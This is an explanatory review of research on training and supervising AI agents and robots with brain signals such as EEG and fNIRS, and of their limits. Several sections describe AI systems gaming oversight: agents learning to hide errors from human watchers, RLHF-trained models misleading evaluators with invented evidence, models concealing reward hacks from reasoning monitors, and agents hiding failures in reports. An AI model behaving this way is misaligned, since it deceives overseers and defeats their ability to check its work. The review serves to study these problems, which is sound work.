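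If there was no such rule, the feedback did not depend on the arm's behaviour. A smooth approach to the object and a crash into an obstacle would have been equally likely to get a bad label, so their average rewards would have been equal. Any improvement would then have to come from luck or from a side effect of adding random numbers to the reward.

If there was a rule for choosing recordings, it must have played recordings of error reactions when the arm made an error. This requires identifying the errors beforehand. The simulator could have done so, since the researchers had an ideal path for their dense reward. In that case, the correct labels came from the simulator, and decoding the EEG only added mistakes to them. The experiment would still usefully show that the learning algorithm can cope with a decoder of this accuracy, but not that the robot got any information from a person's brain.

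The jump from 0.00 to 0.39 in the July study is hard to explain with feedback unrelated to the arm's actions, so some kind of matching seems more likely. The November results fit either explanation. Two control runs would settle the question, one with the recordings shuffled and one with the EEG replaced by the simulator's own labels, flipped at the decoder's error rate. If the arm learned equally well in the second run, the recordings contributed only noise.

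Replaying recorded EEG also obscures how much of a person's time live training could take. The July study trained each agent for 150,000 steps and used two-second stretches of EEG. If every step had needed its own recording, a person would have had to watch each agent for 83 hours. Xu and Akinola designed short sessions that avoid this by using a limited number of labels to train a model of the watcher.

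### Adjusting values with fNIRS

The July 2026 fNIRS study also uses recordings, from a dataset by Santaniello and colleagues, but it pairs each stretch of fNIRS with the actions the person was watching or performing at the time. The researchers trained a simulated arm on these recorded actions and the decoder's labels, then let it continue learning by trial and error without any brain signal. The comparison agent received the same recorded actions without the labels, so any advantage had to come from the labels.

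Adjusting the action values helped most, whether alone or combined with the other two adjustments. Adjusting the replay priorities helped a little, and adjusting the reward made almost no difference. Each learning curve averages only five runs. The signal was most useful at the very start of training, somewhat useful once the agent was succeeding 20% of the time, and useless after that.

The researchers suggest that adjusting values worked best because values influence the agent's behaviour most directly. But the reward is part of the target for the value, so adding the same amount to either one has the same effect on that update. A more likely explanation is that the amounts differed. The formula adds the average of whichever quantity it adjusts. The usual version of this pick-and-place task gives the same reward at every step until the block is in place, so good and bad actions have almost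 the same average reward, and the label hardly affects the amount added. The average values of good and bad actions differ much more because good actions lead to success later. A fixed bonus for good labels and a fixed penalty for bad ones might therefore have made the reward version work too.

To check that the gain came from the brain signal, the researchers flipped some of the decoder's labels at random. As they flipped more, the performance of agents with adjusted values fell back towards that of the comparison agent. The performance of agents with adjusted rewards did not change, as one would expect if the labels had little effect on them.

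This is a sensible test, but one result weakens it. With a flipping probability of 0.5, the two-level decoder's good-or-bad labels were random, yet it performed about as well as the three-level decoder. When the recordings came from people who only watched, the three-level decoder still beat the comparison agent in most conditions. Random labels therefore seem to have preserved some of the gain, perhaps because the formula changes the values of all the recorded actions, whatever their label.

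The test also cannot show where the correct labels came from. The researchers trained each decoder on "all available participant data" and do not mention setting aside the recordings that later trained the robot. If they did not set these aside, the decoder could partly reproduce labels from its own training data, which came from policies that could already do the task. Flipping those labels would harm the robot just as much as flipping genuine readings of the watcher's opinion. The researchers could rule this out by training the decoder on some people and the robot on recordings of others. However, the group's decoders performed close to chance on new people, which would leave the robot little signal to learn from.

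### Predicting the reaction from the scene

In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict a driver's brain response from images of the road. They used the prediction as part of the reward for a self-driving agent, so nobody's brain signals have to be recorded while the agent learns.

The researchers recorded EEG from volunteers in a virtual-reality driving simulator as they followed a car that braked without warning every few seconds. The analysis includes 20 of the 32 volunteers, because the others felt sick or did not engage with the task. The braking produced a positive wave in the EEG 300 to 500 milliseconds later, which was larger when the volunteers had to brake themselves than when a program braked for them. The researchers divided the responses into strong and weak groups of about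 equal size, and the network predicted the group from the images alone with 82% accuracy.

The agent's reward at each step was

reward = −ŷ + collision penalty + idling penalty + reward for keeping a good distance

where ŷ is the predicted probability of a strong brain response. A collision cost 100. The agent therefore learned to avoid scenes that would startle or strain a human driver. The table gives its driving score, out of 100, in a braking task and in a left turn across traffic.

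| Training signal | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| With a reward model from human comparisons | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| With the predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

The improvement over standard training in the braking task is large and probably real, but the lead over training on human comparisons is not reliable. The researchers trained five agents with each method, and if the reported spreads are standard deviations across those five, the 13-point lead in braking has a standard error of about 22 points. It is also unclear whether EEG saved time. Three people spent about ten hours comparing 2,000 pairs of clips, while the braking sessions alone took 20 drivers about eight hours, not counting the time spent fitting caps or the 12 volunteers whose data the researchers could not use.

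The brain signal in this study reflects danger or effort rather than a judgment of an agent, because the volunteers were driving and reacting to a car that braked in front of them. The network's only input is the scene, so its output cannot distinguish a good response to the braking car from a bad one until the next images arrive. The network does provide an early warning that a collision may be near, and that alone could explain why the agent crashed less.

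A signal that is easier to collect than EEG might give the same warning. The simulator provides the distance to the car ahead and the moment that car brakes, and the volunteers' braking showed when they felt they had to slow down. Zhuang and colleagues did not train a network on these labels for comparison, so the study is good evidence that a reward for avoiding dangerous scenes helps, but weak evidence that the reward has to come from EEG. The network is also specific to its scenario, as the researchers acknowledge, so each new kind of hazard would need new recordings.

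### Brain signals against ratings

*Neuroadaptive haptics* (2025) describes the most direct comparison of EEG with explicit ratings, because the same people provided both and the agent learned from them live. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and a vibrating glove, and picked up virtual objects. The agent had to learn which of four kinds of feedback felt most natural when they grasped an object: a colour change alone, or one with a sound, a vibration or both.

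Each person first rated 140 grasps with a slider, and the researchers trained a decoder to distinguish high ratings from low ones using the EEG recorded after each grasp. The decoder was 70% accurate, but this is probably a slight overestimate because the researchers appear to have chosen its features from the same trials they tested it on. The agent then learned twice, once from slider ratings and once from the decoder's output. It stopped when it had chosen the same option five times in a row. The researchers counted that choice as correct if the person had rated that option highest in the first 140 grasps.

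The researchers could analyse data from eight people. The agent found the right option for three of them with ratings and for two with EEG. An agent choosing at random among the four options would be right for two people in eight on average, and for three or more about a third of the time. Neither method worked, so the similar results are not evidence that EEG is nearly as good as ratings. The agent took the same number of steps on average with both, but the number varied too much between people for the researchers to establish that the two were equivalent.

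Decoding errors can't explain the failure with ratings, because no decoder was involved. Some people's opinions changed as they went along. Ratings of the colour change alone and of the vibration rose during the first session, so the option that counted as correct may no longer have been the person's favourite when the agent was learning. The options were also hard to tell apart, and only the difference between vibration and sound was statistically reliable.

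The agent also had too little time. Several runs ended after 25 to 30 grasps, or about seven per option. A decoder that is 70% accurate needs about 11 viewings of each action just to separate a clearly good one from a clearly bad one, and many more when people only slightly prefer one to the other. The researchers suggest collecting feedback more often, which is easier with EEG than with a slider because the person does not have to stop and answer a question. Longer sessions would also provide more data but would give people's preferences and attention more time to drift.

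## The case for brain data as a source of human values

The agents in those experiments learned narrow tasks, and for most of those tasks a programmer could write down what counted as success. Some AI safety researchers hope brain data could help with a harder problem, alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people want even when nobody can specify what that is.

The case for using brain data as a source of human values has four premises: that people's brains carry information about what they value that their words and clicks leave out; that researchers can extract this information; that they can collect enough of it to train AI systems; and that it is harder to fake or game than the approval people state openly.

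The first premise appears in *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, a report on a two-hour meeting of 16 researchers and specialists. It describes text and images as by-products of thought that capture "a tiny fraction of our intentions, thought processes, and values". One proposal from the meeting was to measure well-being across humanity with cheap brain-computer interfaces. Another was to let an AI system test people's reactions to actions it was considering. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a long survey of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) also hold the first premise and treat the second and third as open but promising. The fourth comes from a reply to the workshop report. The reply suggests that a coarse signal of disgust or fear, gathered from several people, may be more trustworthy than ratings from another AI model,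 and adds that existing technology could test this.

### What words and clicks leave out

Mineault and colleagues expect brain data to help most where people struggle to label or explain what they do. A driver who swerves in time, for instance, often can't describe how. They also list states that may not match a person's behaviour, such as motivation and trust. For example, an employee may praise a manager's plan while expecting it to fail, and a system that learned only from the praise would get the employee's opinion of the plan wrong.

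Forecasting studies provide the best evidence for this premise. In *When Brain Beats Behavior* (Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson, 2017), 30 people decided whether to fund projects from a crowdfunding website while lying in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen throughout the brain. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and in the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain that responds to reward, predicted each person's choices. Only activity in the nucleus accumbens also forecast which projects would reach their funding goals online weeks later.

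*Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice* reports two more studies of this kind. The volunteers' choices predicted an internet market better when the volunteers resembled its customers in age, sex and other demographic traits. Forecasts based on their brain activity still worked when the resemblance was weaker.

These results are persuasive because the researchers checked the brain data against later events outside the laboratory. But the nucleus accumbens lies far too deep for an fNIRS headband to measure, and EEG locates activity poorly. The studies also forecast what people would pay for, which often differs from what they would endorse on reflection.

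### Extracting the information and collecting enough

Mineault and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they had yet to see brain data improve a model in a way directly relevant to safety. In the closest attempt they cite, *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) trained three small language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral judgements, on a set of written moral judgements, or on both. The training did not significantly improve the match between the models' internal activity and the brain recordings. Mineault and colleagues suggest that the dataset may have been too small, so this is weak evidence against the idea that values can be extracted from brain data. They also describe speech models that got better at understanding meaning after training on fMRI, which shows that brain recordings can improve a model, but not that they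 can teach it values.

The evidence from EEG is more discouraging. Adding EEG data to text improved a decoder by less than four percentage points in the film-review study, and a decoder could not distinguish comments that readers agreed with from those they rejected.

Collecting enough hours of recordings looks feasible. According to *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026), a single large model of brain activity needs tens of thousands of hours. A thousand people wearing a device for 20 hours each would supply 20,000 hours, which a large company could afford. The paper warns that demand from AI developers will probably increase the incentive to record people outside clinics and laboratories. However, these recordings are unlabelled, so a model can learn from them what brain activity looks like, but not what the wearer thought of an AI system's answer.

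Mineault and colleagues propose a stricter test. Brain data is worth collecting if it contains information that behaviour can't reveal, or if it provides more information per dollar. Their benchmark is 10 bits per second, an estimate of the most information people express through a wide range of behaviour. In their survey, electrodes inside the skull reached up to 13.3 bits per second, EEG-based spelling 1.3, and fNIRS 0.078. One EEG method reached 16.9, but it relies on a response to flickering images, and the researchers consider it less relevant to training AI.

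Those spelling rates come from people who were trying to communicate. For a decoder that guesses whether a watcher approves, the information in each guess is

I = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

where q is the decoder's accuracy, approval and disapproval are equally common, and the decoder is equally accurate on both. A button press that is always right carries 1 bit. At 80% accuracy a guess carries 0.28 bits, so it takes about four guesses to match one press. At 70% it takes about eight, and at 55%, which is typical of some decoders on new people, it takes 138.

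Brain data could still cost less than ratings if people wore the sensors anyway. Another reply to the workshop report suggests collecting signals through headphones with built-in EEG. Their owners would produce data all day without being paid to rate things, so even 138 guesses from brain data might cost less than one button press. The developer would also need to know what each person was reacting to, which is much harder when they are walking down a street than when they are reading a chatbot's answer.

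### The sceptics

niplav (2021), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, argues that a brain interface only speeds up what a person can already do at a keyboard. If it makes a supervisor twice as fast, the advantage disappears once the AI system becomes twice as capable. niplav also thinks it unlikely that the brain keeps its ultimate goals separate from habits and from the means to those goals, in a form that a machine could use. Finally, work on brain interfaces takes effort away from other research. niplav's standard of comparison is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, and brain interfaces arguably fall short of it.

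In the replies, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says that the best argument for brain interfaces he has seen is Tim Urban's 37,000-word essay about the implant company Neuralink, but that he did not find it convincing. Another reply quotes Carl Shulman, who objects that creating a safe AI by linking it to a human brain requires a safe AI to link to, which makes the link unnecessary. Urban's essay and Shulman's objection are both about merging people with machines, so neither reply settles whether brain recordings would make good training data.

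niplav's argument about speed does apply to training data, but it assumes that everything useful in the brain can also reach the keyboard. If the first premise is true, a recording can contain something that typing never would, however long the person typed.

That answer raises another problem, because developers need labels to train and check a decoder, and the labels normally come from what people say or do. Developers can simply ask people about the reactions they can report, and usually have nothing to check a decoder against for the reactions they can't. The crowdfunding studies avoided this problem by waiting to see which projects raised money, but a developer could also train an AI system directly on those results. Brain data is most promising where outcomes arrive too late or too rarely to train an AI system on, but often enough to test a decoder, and nobody has shown that questions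 of value meet these conditions.

niplav came away from the exercise slightly more favourable, raising the estimated value of such research by a factor of about 1.5 while still ranking other approaches well above it.

### First reactions and considered judgements

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether their savings will last until they are 90, and the correct answer is no. They may well react worse to that answer than to a false yes. Or suppose the system advises a patient to have an infected toe amputated. The patient recoils at first, but agrees after talking to a surgeon and taking a night to think. EEG and fNIRS measure responses that end within seconds, long before the patient decides. If the developer used these responses as a reward, the system would learn to tell the first person that their money will last and to recommend another course of antibiotics to the second.

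The forecasting studies make this problem look worse. *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice* attributes its results to early emotional responses, which seem to vary less between groups of people than the deliberation that follows. This is useful for predicting sales, but for alignment it suggests that the part of a decision that generalizes best from brain recordings comes before any deliberation.

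Mineault and colleagues describe further reasons why the brain's own reward signal is a poor target to copy. It has many components, including food, sleep, affection and social recognition, and these change over a lifetime. Many also weaken as a person gets more of them, so the same dinner suggestion would get a different score before and after a meal. The researchers therefore suggest working out what the human rewards are, building the desirable ones into AI systems, and leaving out others, such as aggression and the pursuit of power. But choosing which to leave out requires considered judgement, which a recording of first reactions doesn't contain.

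A developer could instead train the decoder to predict people's considered judgement. People would wear the sensor while reading the advice and give their verdict a day later. The decoder might learn that people who recoil from surgery at first often consent to it later. But the verdicts would be ordinary explicit feedback, and a model given only the advice could learn from them too. The recording would have to improve on that model's predictions, as in the film-review study.

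First reactions are still useful when the stated answer is wrong. For example, a customer may agree to a pushy sales pitch while feeling uneasy about it. If the decoder were reliable, a mismatch between the reaction and the answer would be a good reason to ask the customer again later, but not to overrule them.

### Looking right instead of being right

Brain signals are plausibly hard for the person wearing the sensor to fake. A bored rater can press buttons at random, but can't easily produce a convincing error response to every mistake and to nothing else. An agent in training, however, only has to change what the person perceives to game the signal, because the person's brain will respond to a false impression as if it were true.

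Suppose that an agent loses reward whenever the decoder raises an alarm. Let a be the share of its actions that are errors, n the share of those errors that the watcher notices, s the chance of an alarm when the watcher notices an error, and f the chance of an alarm otherwise. Then

share of actions that raise an alarm = f + a × n × (s − f)

The agent's reward depends on a and n only through their product. If 20% of its actions are errors and the watcher notices 60% of them, the watcher perceives an error in 12% of actions. The agent can reduce this to 6% by making half as many errors, or by making the same number and letting the watcher notice only 30% of them, and it earns the same reward either way. If 25% of its actions are errors but the watcher notices only 20% of them, the figure falls to 5% and the agent earns more than it would have by halving its errors. A better decoder widens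 the gap between s and f, which strengthens the incentive to reduce the product but does not favour making fewer errors over making them less noticeable.

The agent will probably learn either to fix its mistakes or to hide them, whichever is easier. Early in training, fixing them may well be easier, because clumsy mistakes are easy to notice and fix. Later, the mistakes that remain are the ones that are hard to avoid, and hiding them may be easier to learn.

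Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, observed something very close to this with ordinary approval. They trained a small language model to answer questions about long passages, using a reward model that imitated human judgements. People had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The share of answers they approved rose by 6 percentage points after training, but the share of correct answers barely rose. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. In the terms used above, n fell from 59% to 35% while a hardly changed.

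The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In a second task, a model learned to write faulty programs that were harder to read and passed the simple tests people used to check them. Nobody had told either model to mislead. The models were small by today's standards and the people checking their work had little time, so the size of the effect may be different in current systems. The incentive to mislead is still there, and more capable models have more ways to do it.

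An EEG cap would not have helped those readers much. Many were confident that the wrong answers were right, and an error that a person doesn't notice seems to leave no usable trace in the recording. The cap could have picked up doubts that readers felt and ignored, but a model trained to score well on the cap's readings would also be rewarded for removing those doubts.

Google has reported a related effect in the reasoning that its models write while working out an answer, which developers read for signs of reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task properly). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, analyses a small training run in which the training pressure also reached this reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated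 with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure made the model mention hacking less.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, and the number it did not mention rose from 11 to 46. A developer who counted only the mentioned hacks would have seen a modest improvement.

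The comparison with brain signals is imperfect because a model writes its own reasoning and can change it directly, but can affect a watcher's brain only through what the watcher sees and hears. This indirect influence should take longer to learn. The study by Wen and colleagues shows that models can learn it, even from a reward model that merely imitates people. An agent might also find weaknesses in the decoder. For example, an agent that can make sounds might learn to play a cheerful one with every mistake, because conflicting sounds make the watcher's response harder to decode. niplav raises a similar concern about supervisors who inspect an AI system's inner workings. If the brain interface is read-only, the system can't take control of the supervisor directly, but it could still arrange what the supervisor sees.

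### Neuroadaptive overfitting

Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a paper from September, names a version of this problem in devices that help people speak or move. In neuroadaptive overfitting, a device keeps adapting to its user in ways that improve some short-term sign of success while the user's lasting goals suffer. Nagarajan writes the condition as

ΔP > 0 while ΔG < 0

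where P is the short-term measure and G is a goal that the researchers chose in advance.

A person who cannot speak might use an implant that completes sentences automatically. The device detects that the user accepts short, bland sentences quickly, so it offers more of them. Words per minute (P) rise, while the share of sentences that the user would call their own (G) falls. The decoder may still be reading the brain accurately, so this differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model fits its training data but fails on new data.

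Nagarajan's definition also requires the device's behaviour to change in response to the user over repeated use. A fixed program that always completes sentences too readily only gives too much help. To test whether the assistance is the cause, Nagarajan suggests holding the decoded brain signal constant and comparing different kinds of assistance. As a safeguard, Nagarajan proposes that the device act quickly when the user's intention is clear and little is at stake, offer alternatives when the intention is less clear, and ask for confirmation or hand back control when a mistake would be serious.

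The paper is conceptual and contains no experiment, so how often this happens is unknown. Nagarajan links the idea to sycophancy in AI models trained on human feedback, and the mechanism is much the same. The definition adds a requirement to name G beforehand and measure it separately. For an agent trained on a watcher's error responses, P would be the fall in those responses, and G would be the share of actions that an independent check finds correct. If the responses become rarer and G falls, the agent is learning to look right to the watcher. If the responses become rarer and G stays level, training has not met Nagarajan's strict condition, but the agent has still gained reward without getting better.

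### Keeping the signal out of training

One way to address these concerns is to use brain signals only for evaluation. An agent that is never rewarded for avoiding error responses has no direct incentive to suppress them. Google's comparison run offers some support for this, since talk of hacking did not fall when the grader could not see the reasoning.

The rule has two drawbacks. First, the developer can't use the signal to improve the agent, though a little training on a monitor's output can help. In *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, a second language model checked an agent's reasoning for reward hacking. Adding its verdicts to the reward produced more capable and better-aligned agents as long as the optimisation was light. Second, evaluation needs people in headsets for each new version of the agent, whereas a reward model trained on their reactions can replace them.

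The rule is also hard to keep. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of an agent without the signal and releases the one that triggers the fewest error responses. If the versions vary equally and independently in quality and in how well they hide their errors, and both count equally towards the score, the winner will on average be about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean on each, so the developer has selected for hiding errors as strongly as for quality. Choosing once among ten versions exerts far less pressure than thousands of training steps, but developers who evaluate every month and keep the versions that score well will add to that pressure each time.

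A bigger problem is that brain signals depend on the same perceptions as ordinary ratings. A model's written reasoning is separate evidence from its final answer, so it can stay informative if developers train only the answer. But a person watching an agent forms a single impression of each action, which determines both their rating and their brain's error response. If developers train the agent on ratings, as in RLHF, and it learns to hide its errors from people, the error response will disappear along with the negative ratings, even though the developers never trained on EEG. Evaluators who know more than the original raters would notice more of the hidden errors, whether or not anyone recorded their EEG.

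To protect the brain signal fully, developers would have to stop training on any human approval and rely on checks that don't depend on impressions, such as thorough software tests or measured outcomes. Those checks are missing for many of the tasks where people hoped brain data would help.

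## Using the signal to supervise a working agent

Developers who don't use brain signals to train an agent could still offer them to the person who supervises the finished agent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks". In its framework, the overseer monitors the AI system, assesses the risk, decides whether to act, and intervenes if necessary. Some overseers work in real time and correct or halt individual outputs. Others look at patterns over days or weeks and may have the system retrained, or enforce laws and contracts.

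An error response is involuntary, so wearing an EEG cap near a machine doesn't by itself count as overseeing it under this definition. An overseer also needs the authority to intervene and a workable way to do it. Gaube and colleagues add that monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. An error response comes after these steps, so it can convey a judgement the overseer has already formed but can't make up for a log the overseer never opened.

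### Stopping, flagging and checking attention

A brain signal could stop an action, flag a moment for later review, or show that the supervisor's attention has lapsed. These uses differ in how fast the signal has to be and how much harm a false alarm does.

| Use | Time available | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop an action | Often under a second | Work halts, or the machine abandons a correct action |
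| Flag a moment for review | Minutes to days | Someone checks a moment when nothing went wrong |
| Detect lapsed attention | Minutes | An unneeded break or second check |

Stopping the agent mid-action is the hardest use of the signal. If a decoder needs 0.8 seconds of EEG, a robot hand moving at half a metre per second travels another 40 centimetres before the decoder can respond. That is soon enough to interrupt a long reach in the wrong direction, but too late to keep the hand from hitting a glass next to it. False alarms are also a serious problem, since the continuous decoder from Graz would raise about four a minute while the robot made no mistakes.

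Flagging actions for review is still useful with many more false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 20 of them wrong, and the decoder flags 73% of the wrong actions and 30% of the right ones, as the average decoder did in the maze experiment. A reviewer would check about 309 flagged actions and find about 15 of the 20 errors. A random sample of the same size would contain about six errors. If the watcher was distracted during half the errors, the reviewer would find about ten. fNIRS is fast enough for this use because the reviewer can look back a few seconds before each flag.

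A lapse of attention can last for minutes, so the decoder can combine many readings. If it is right about each half-minute 70% of the time, close to the accuracy for memory load in the Tufts workload dataset, a majority vote over ten and a half minutes would be right about 97% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent, but a loose electrode could spoil every reading in a row. Low mental workload is also not the same as inattention, since an expert may follow an easy task closely without much effort. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. Unlike the other uses of the signal, a warning about attention can help even when the supervisor has not noticed any error.

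### The MIT robot

In the best-known attempt to correct a robot with EEG, reported in *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (2017), Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues seated people half a metre from a Baxter robot at MIT. A light showed the person which of two objects was correct. The robot chose at random, with a 70% chance of being right, and moved its arm sideways to reveal its choice. A switch under the arm recorded when the movement began. The decoder, trained on that person's first 50 trials, collected 0.8 seconds of EEG and took another 10 to 30 milliseconds to classify it. If it detected an error response, the robot switched to the other object.

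Five people took part in the live version, and the researchers analysed data from four. They charted the live performance but gave no accuracy figure. *Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation* (Welke, Behncke and colleagues, 2017) describes the live performance as around chance level. When the MIT group later trained and tested decoders on recordings from the whole session, accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 56.5% with shuffled labels.

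Even at 64% accuracy, obeying the EEG decoder would have made this robot less successful. With only two objects, a robot that kept or switched its choice as the decoder indicated would reach the right one whenever the decoder was right, or 64% of the time. A robot that ignored the decoder would succeed 70% of the time. Automatic switching between two options helps only if the decoder is more accurate than the robot. However, the researchers set the decoder to favour catching errors because a missed error could injure someone, and success rates do not reflect that priority.

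The experiment's more promising result was a second brain response, about twice as strong as the first, which occurred when the robot misread the first and made the wrong decision. In recordings analysed afterwards, a decoder identified these second responses with 74.0% accuracy, and with 86.5% accuracy when the robot had switched away from a correct choice. If the robot had been allowed to switch again, it might have been right about 74% of the time, slightly better than ignoring the EEG, but the researchers did not test this live.

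*Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals* (DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues, 2018) gave EEG a smaller role than the group's previous system had. A robot chose among three drilling spots on a mock aircraft body. If the system detected an error response in the supervisor's EEG, the robot stopped and asked for help. The supervisor then bent a wrist left or right to select the correct spot, and sensors on the forearm detected the movement. The supervisor could also interrupt with a gesture if the EEG decoder missed an error. None of the seven people who used the system had supplied training data for the EEG or gesture decoder. The robot's initial choice was right in 69.5% of trials, and its final choice in 97.3%.

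Most of the success probably came from the gestures. EEG could halt the robot but not direct it to the right spot, and a supervisor could correct a mistake with gestures alone. The study had no condition without EEG, so it could not measure how much EEG added. Trials in which EEG detected an error and the supervisor then chose a new spot took 8.2 seconds longer than trials without intervention. When the supervisor interrupted by gesture, the delay was 5.6 seconds. The two groups of trials may have needed different numbers of gestures, but these figures don't suggest that EEG saved time. The gesture detector also produced only 17 false alarms in about 300 minutes, a much lower rate than the Graz EEG decoder's.

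Better equipment alone doesn't solve the problem. Welke and colleagues recorded EEG from 128 electrodes in a shielded cabin while people watched videos of a robot pouring orange juice into a cup or spilling it. In a second experiment, robots tried to pick up a ball. Sessions lasted five to seven hours. The decoders beat chance for most people, but often only slightly, and the researchers concluded that practical use would require better methods or electrodes inside the skull. Some later studies had no live watcher. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, for example, used replayed recordings.

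### Buttons, faces and automated checks

A decoder of perceived errors is of little use when the supervisor can press a button. In the maze experiment by Liu and colleagues, the best EEG decoder matched people's button presses about 91% of the time, but a machine connected to the button would have detected them all without a decoder. A press also shows that the person wants the machine to stop, whereas an error response in the brain may only mean that they noticed a small mistake and would rather let the work continue.

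A camera can pick up people's reactions without deliberate effort from them or equipment on their heads. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (*Why the face?*, 2025) showed people 30 short videos, 20 of which contained a human or robot failure. They recorded the viewers' faces with a webcam and with infrared cameras on a neckband. On people it had not been trained on, a program using the neckband data recognised reactions to failure with 65.8% accuracy, compared with 60.6% using facial features from the webcam. About 58% of the data came from videos without a failure, so always answering "no failure" would be almost as accurate as using the webcam.

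Accuracy rose to 84.7% for the neckband and 78.8% for the webcam when the program also trained on 5% of the tested person's data. But the researchers picked that 5% at random from recordings with 12 frames a second, so the training data probably contained near-copies of the test data. The scores on new people are more trustworthy. Based on those, reading faces seems about as unreliable as the MIT group's EEG decoding, though the tasks were very different.

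People's reactions are easy to see but hard to interpret outside the laboratory. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and filmed 49 customers. Of the robot's 43 errors, 42 (98%) drew a visible reaction. Human coders found these reactions by studying the video around errors they already knew about, so the 98% doesn't measure how accurately an automatic detector would perform. On average, the first reaction came 18.8 seconds after the error. The delay varied widely, and customers waiting for coffee are less attentive than a supervisor on duty, but a delay like that is too long for an emergency stop.

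Smiles would be a poor way to detect errors, because people smiled after 60% of errors but also smiled at error-free moments in 62% of the interactions. Shocked expressions and grimaces were more specific, but each followed fewer than a quarter of errors. Some customers reacted to things the robot did by design, such as gripping the cup tightly, and these reactions would probably also mislead an EEG decoder. Speech was more informative than facial expressions or EEG could be. For 58% of errors, people said more than that an error had happened, for example that the robot had dropped the capsule. Groups did this for nearly every error, but people on their own did it for only 15%.

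In *ERR@HRI*, a series of research competitions, teams detect robot errors from several kinds of human reaction at once. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (2026) adds the task of anticipating errors. Combining signals may well help when they fail for different reasons. But if the person hasn't noticed the error, their face, voice and brain activity won't show a reaction to it.

Automated checks do not have this limit. A sensor in the gripper can detect a dropped block, a test can detect broken code, and a program can compare an agent's report with the log of what it did. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends such checks for properties that require no human judgement, which leaves people more attention for the rest. Automated checks can also cover every action, but someone has to specify what counts as a failure or trust another AI model to recognise one.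 A brain signal could add the most when no program can judge the result and the supervisor notices the problem but has no easy way to report it.

### People who cannot press a button

People with severe paralysis meet all of these conditions, and Welke and colleagues name them as the intended users of brain-controlled robots. For someone who can neither speak nor move a finger, the alternatives to an unreliable stop signal are also slow or tiring, such as selecting letters with EEG.

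The gap between perceived and actual errors also matters less here. If an assistive arm reaches for the water when its user wants the juice, the movement is wrong because of what the user wants, which an automated check can't detect. The calculation for the MIT robot also changes. A robot guessing which of two drinks the user wants would be right half the time, so a decoder with 64% accuracy would improve its choices instead of making them worse.

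Most of the evidence comes from people without disabilities, including all the participants in Freiburg. *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials* (2020), an exception, tested live detection in people with a spinal cord injury, using a generic decoder instead of one fitted to each person. A generic decoder can spare users long calibration sessions, which are hardest on the people who most need the device. Because a spinal cord injury leaves the brain intact, these results may not carry over to diseases that affect the brain.

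Surgeons, pilots and others whose hands are busy might also benefit, but most of them can speak or use a foot pedal.

### Agents that nobody watches

Many AI agents now work for hours on text and code, often in teams, and no one follows each step. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents producing plans, reasoning, tool calls and messages faster than a user can review them. Agents may edit or delete files without drawing attention to it. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of several interacting agents, which may need guardrails built in before they start work.

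A decoder of perceived errors can catch only the errors that a supervisor reads and notices, which may be a small share of the total. Suppose five agents each write 1,000 words a minute for eight hours, or 2.4 million words altogether. At 250 words a minute without a break, a supervisor would read 120,000 of them, or 5%. If the errors are spread evenly and the supervisor notices 60% of those on the pages they read, even a perfect decoder would catch 3% of all errors. Using automated checks to choose which 5% the supervisor reads could raise that figure a great deal.

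Errors in this kind of work also lack the sudden onset that EEG decoders depend on. When a coding agent skips a necessary test, the supervisor has nothing to see at the time. The consequences may appear days later, when no one is recording the supervisor's EEG.

The supervisor does see requests for approval and summaries of finished work, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend that agents present related changes together for review. A system could record the supervisor's EEG while they read this material, as in the experiment on hallucinated picture descriptions. But the supervisor would be reacting to the agent's account of its work, and Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents concealed failures in their reports. The EEG would not reveal a false summary that the supervisor found convincing.

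Checking whether users are paying attention suits this work better. Users who face one approval request after another stop looking closely at what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. They warn that if developers train agents on hasty approvals as signs of success, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed plans that invite more hasty approvals. With a reliable measure of attention, developers could identify hasty approvals and leave them out of training.

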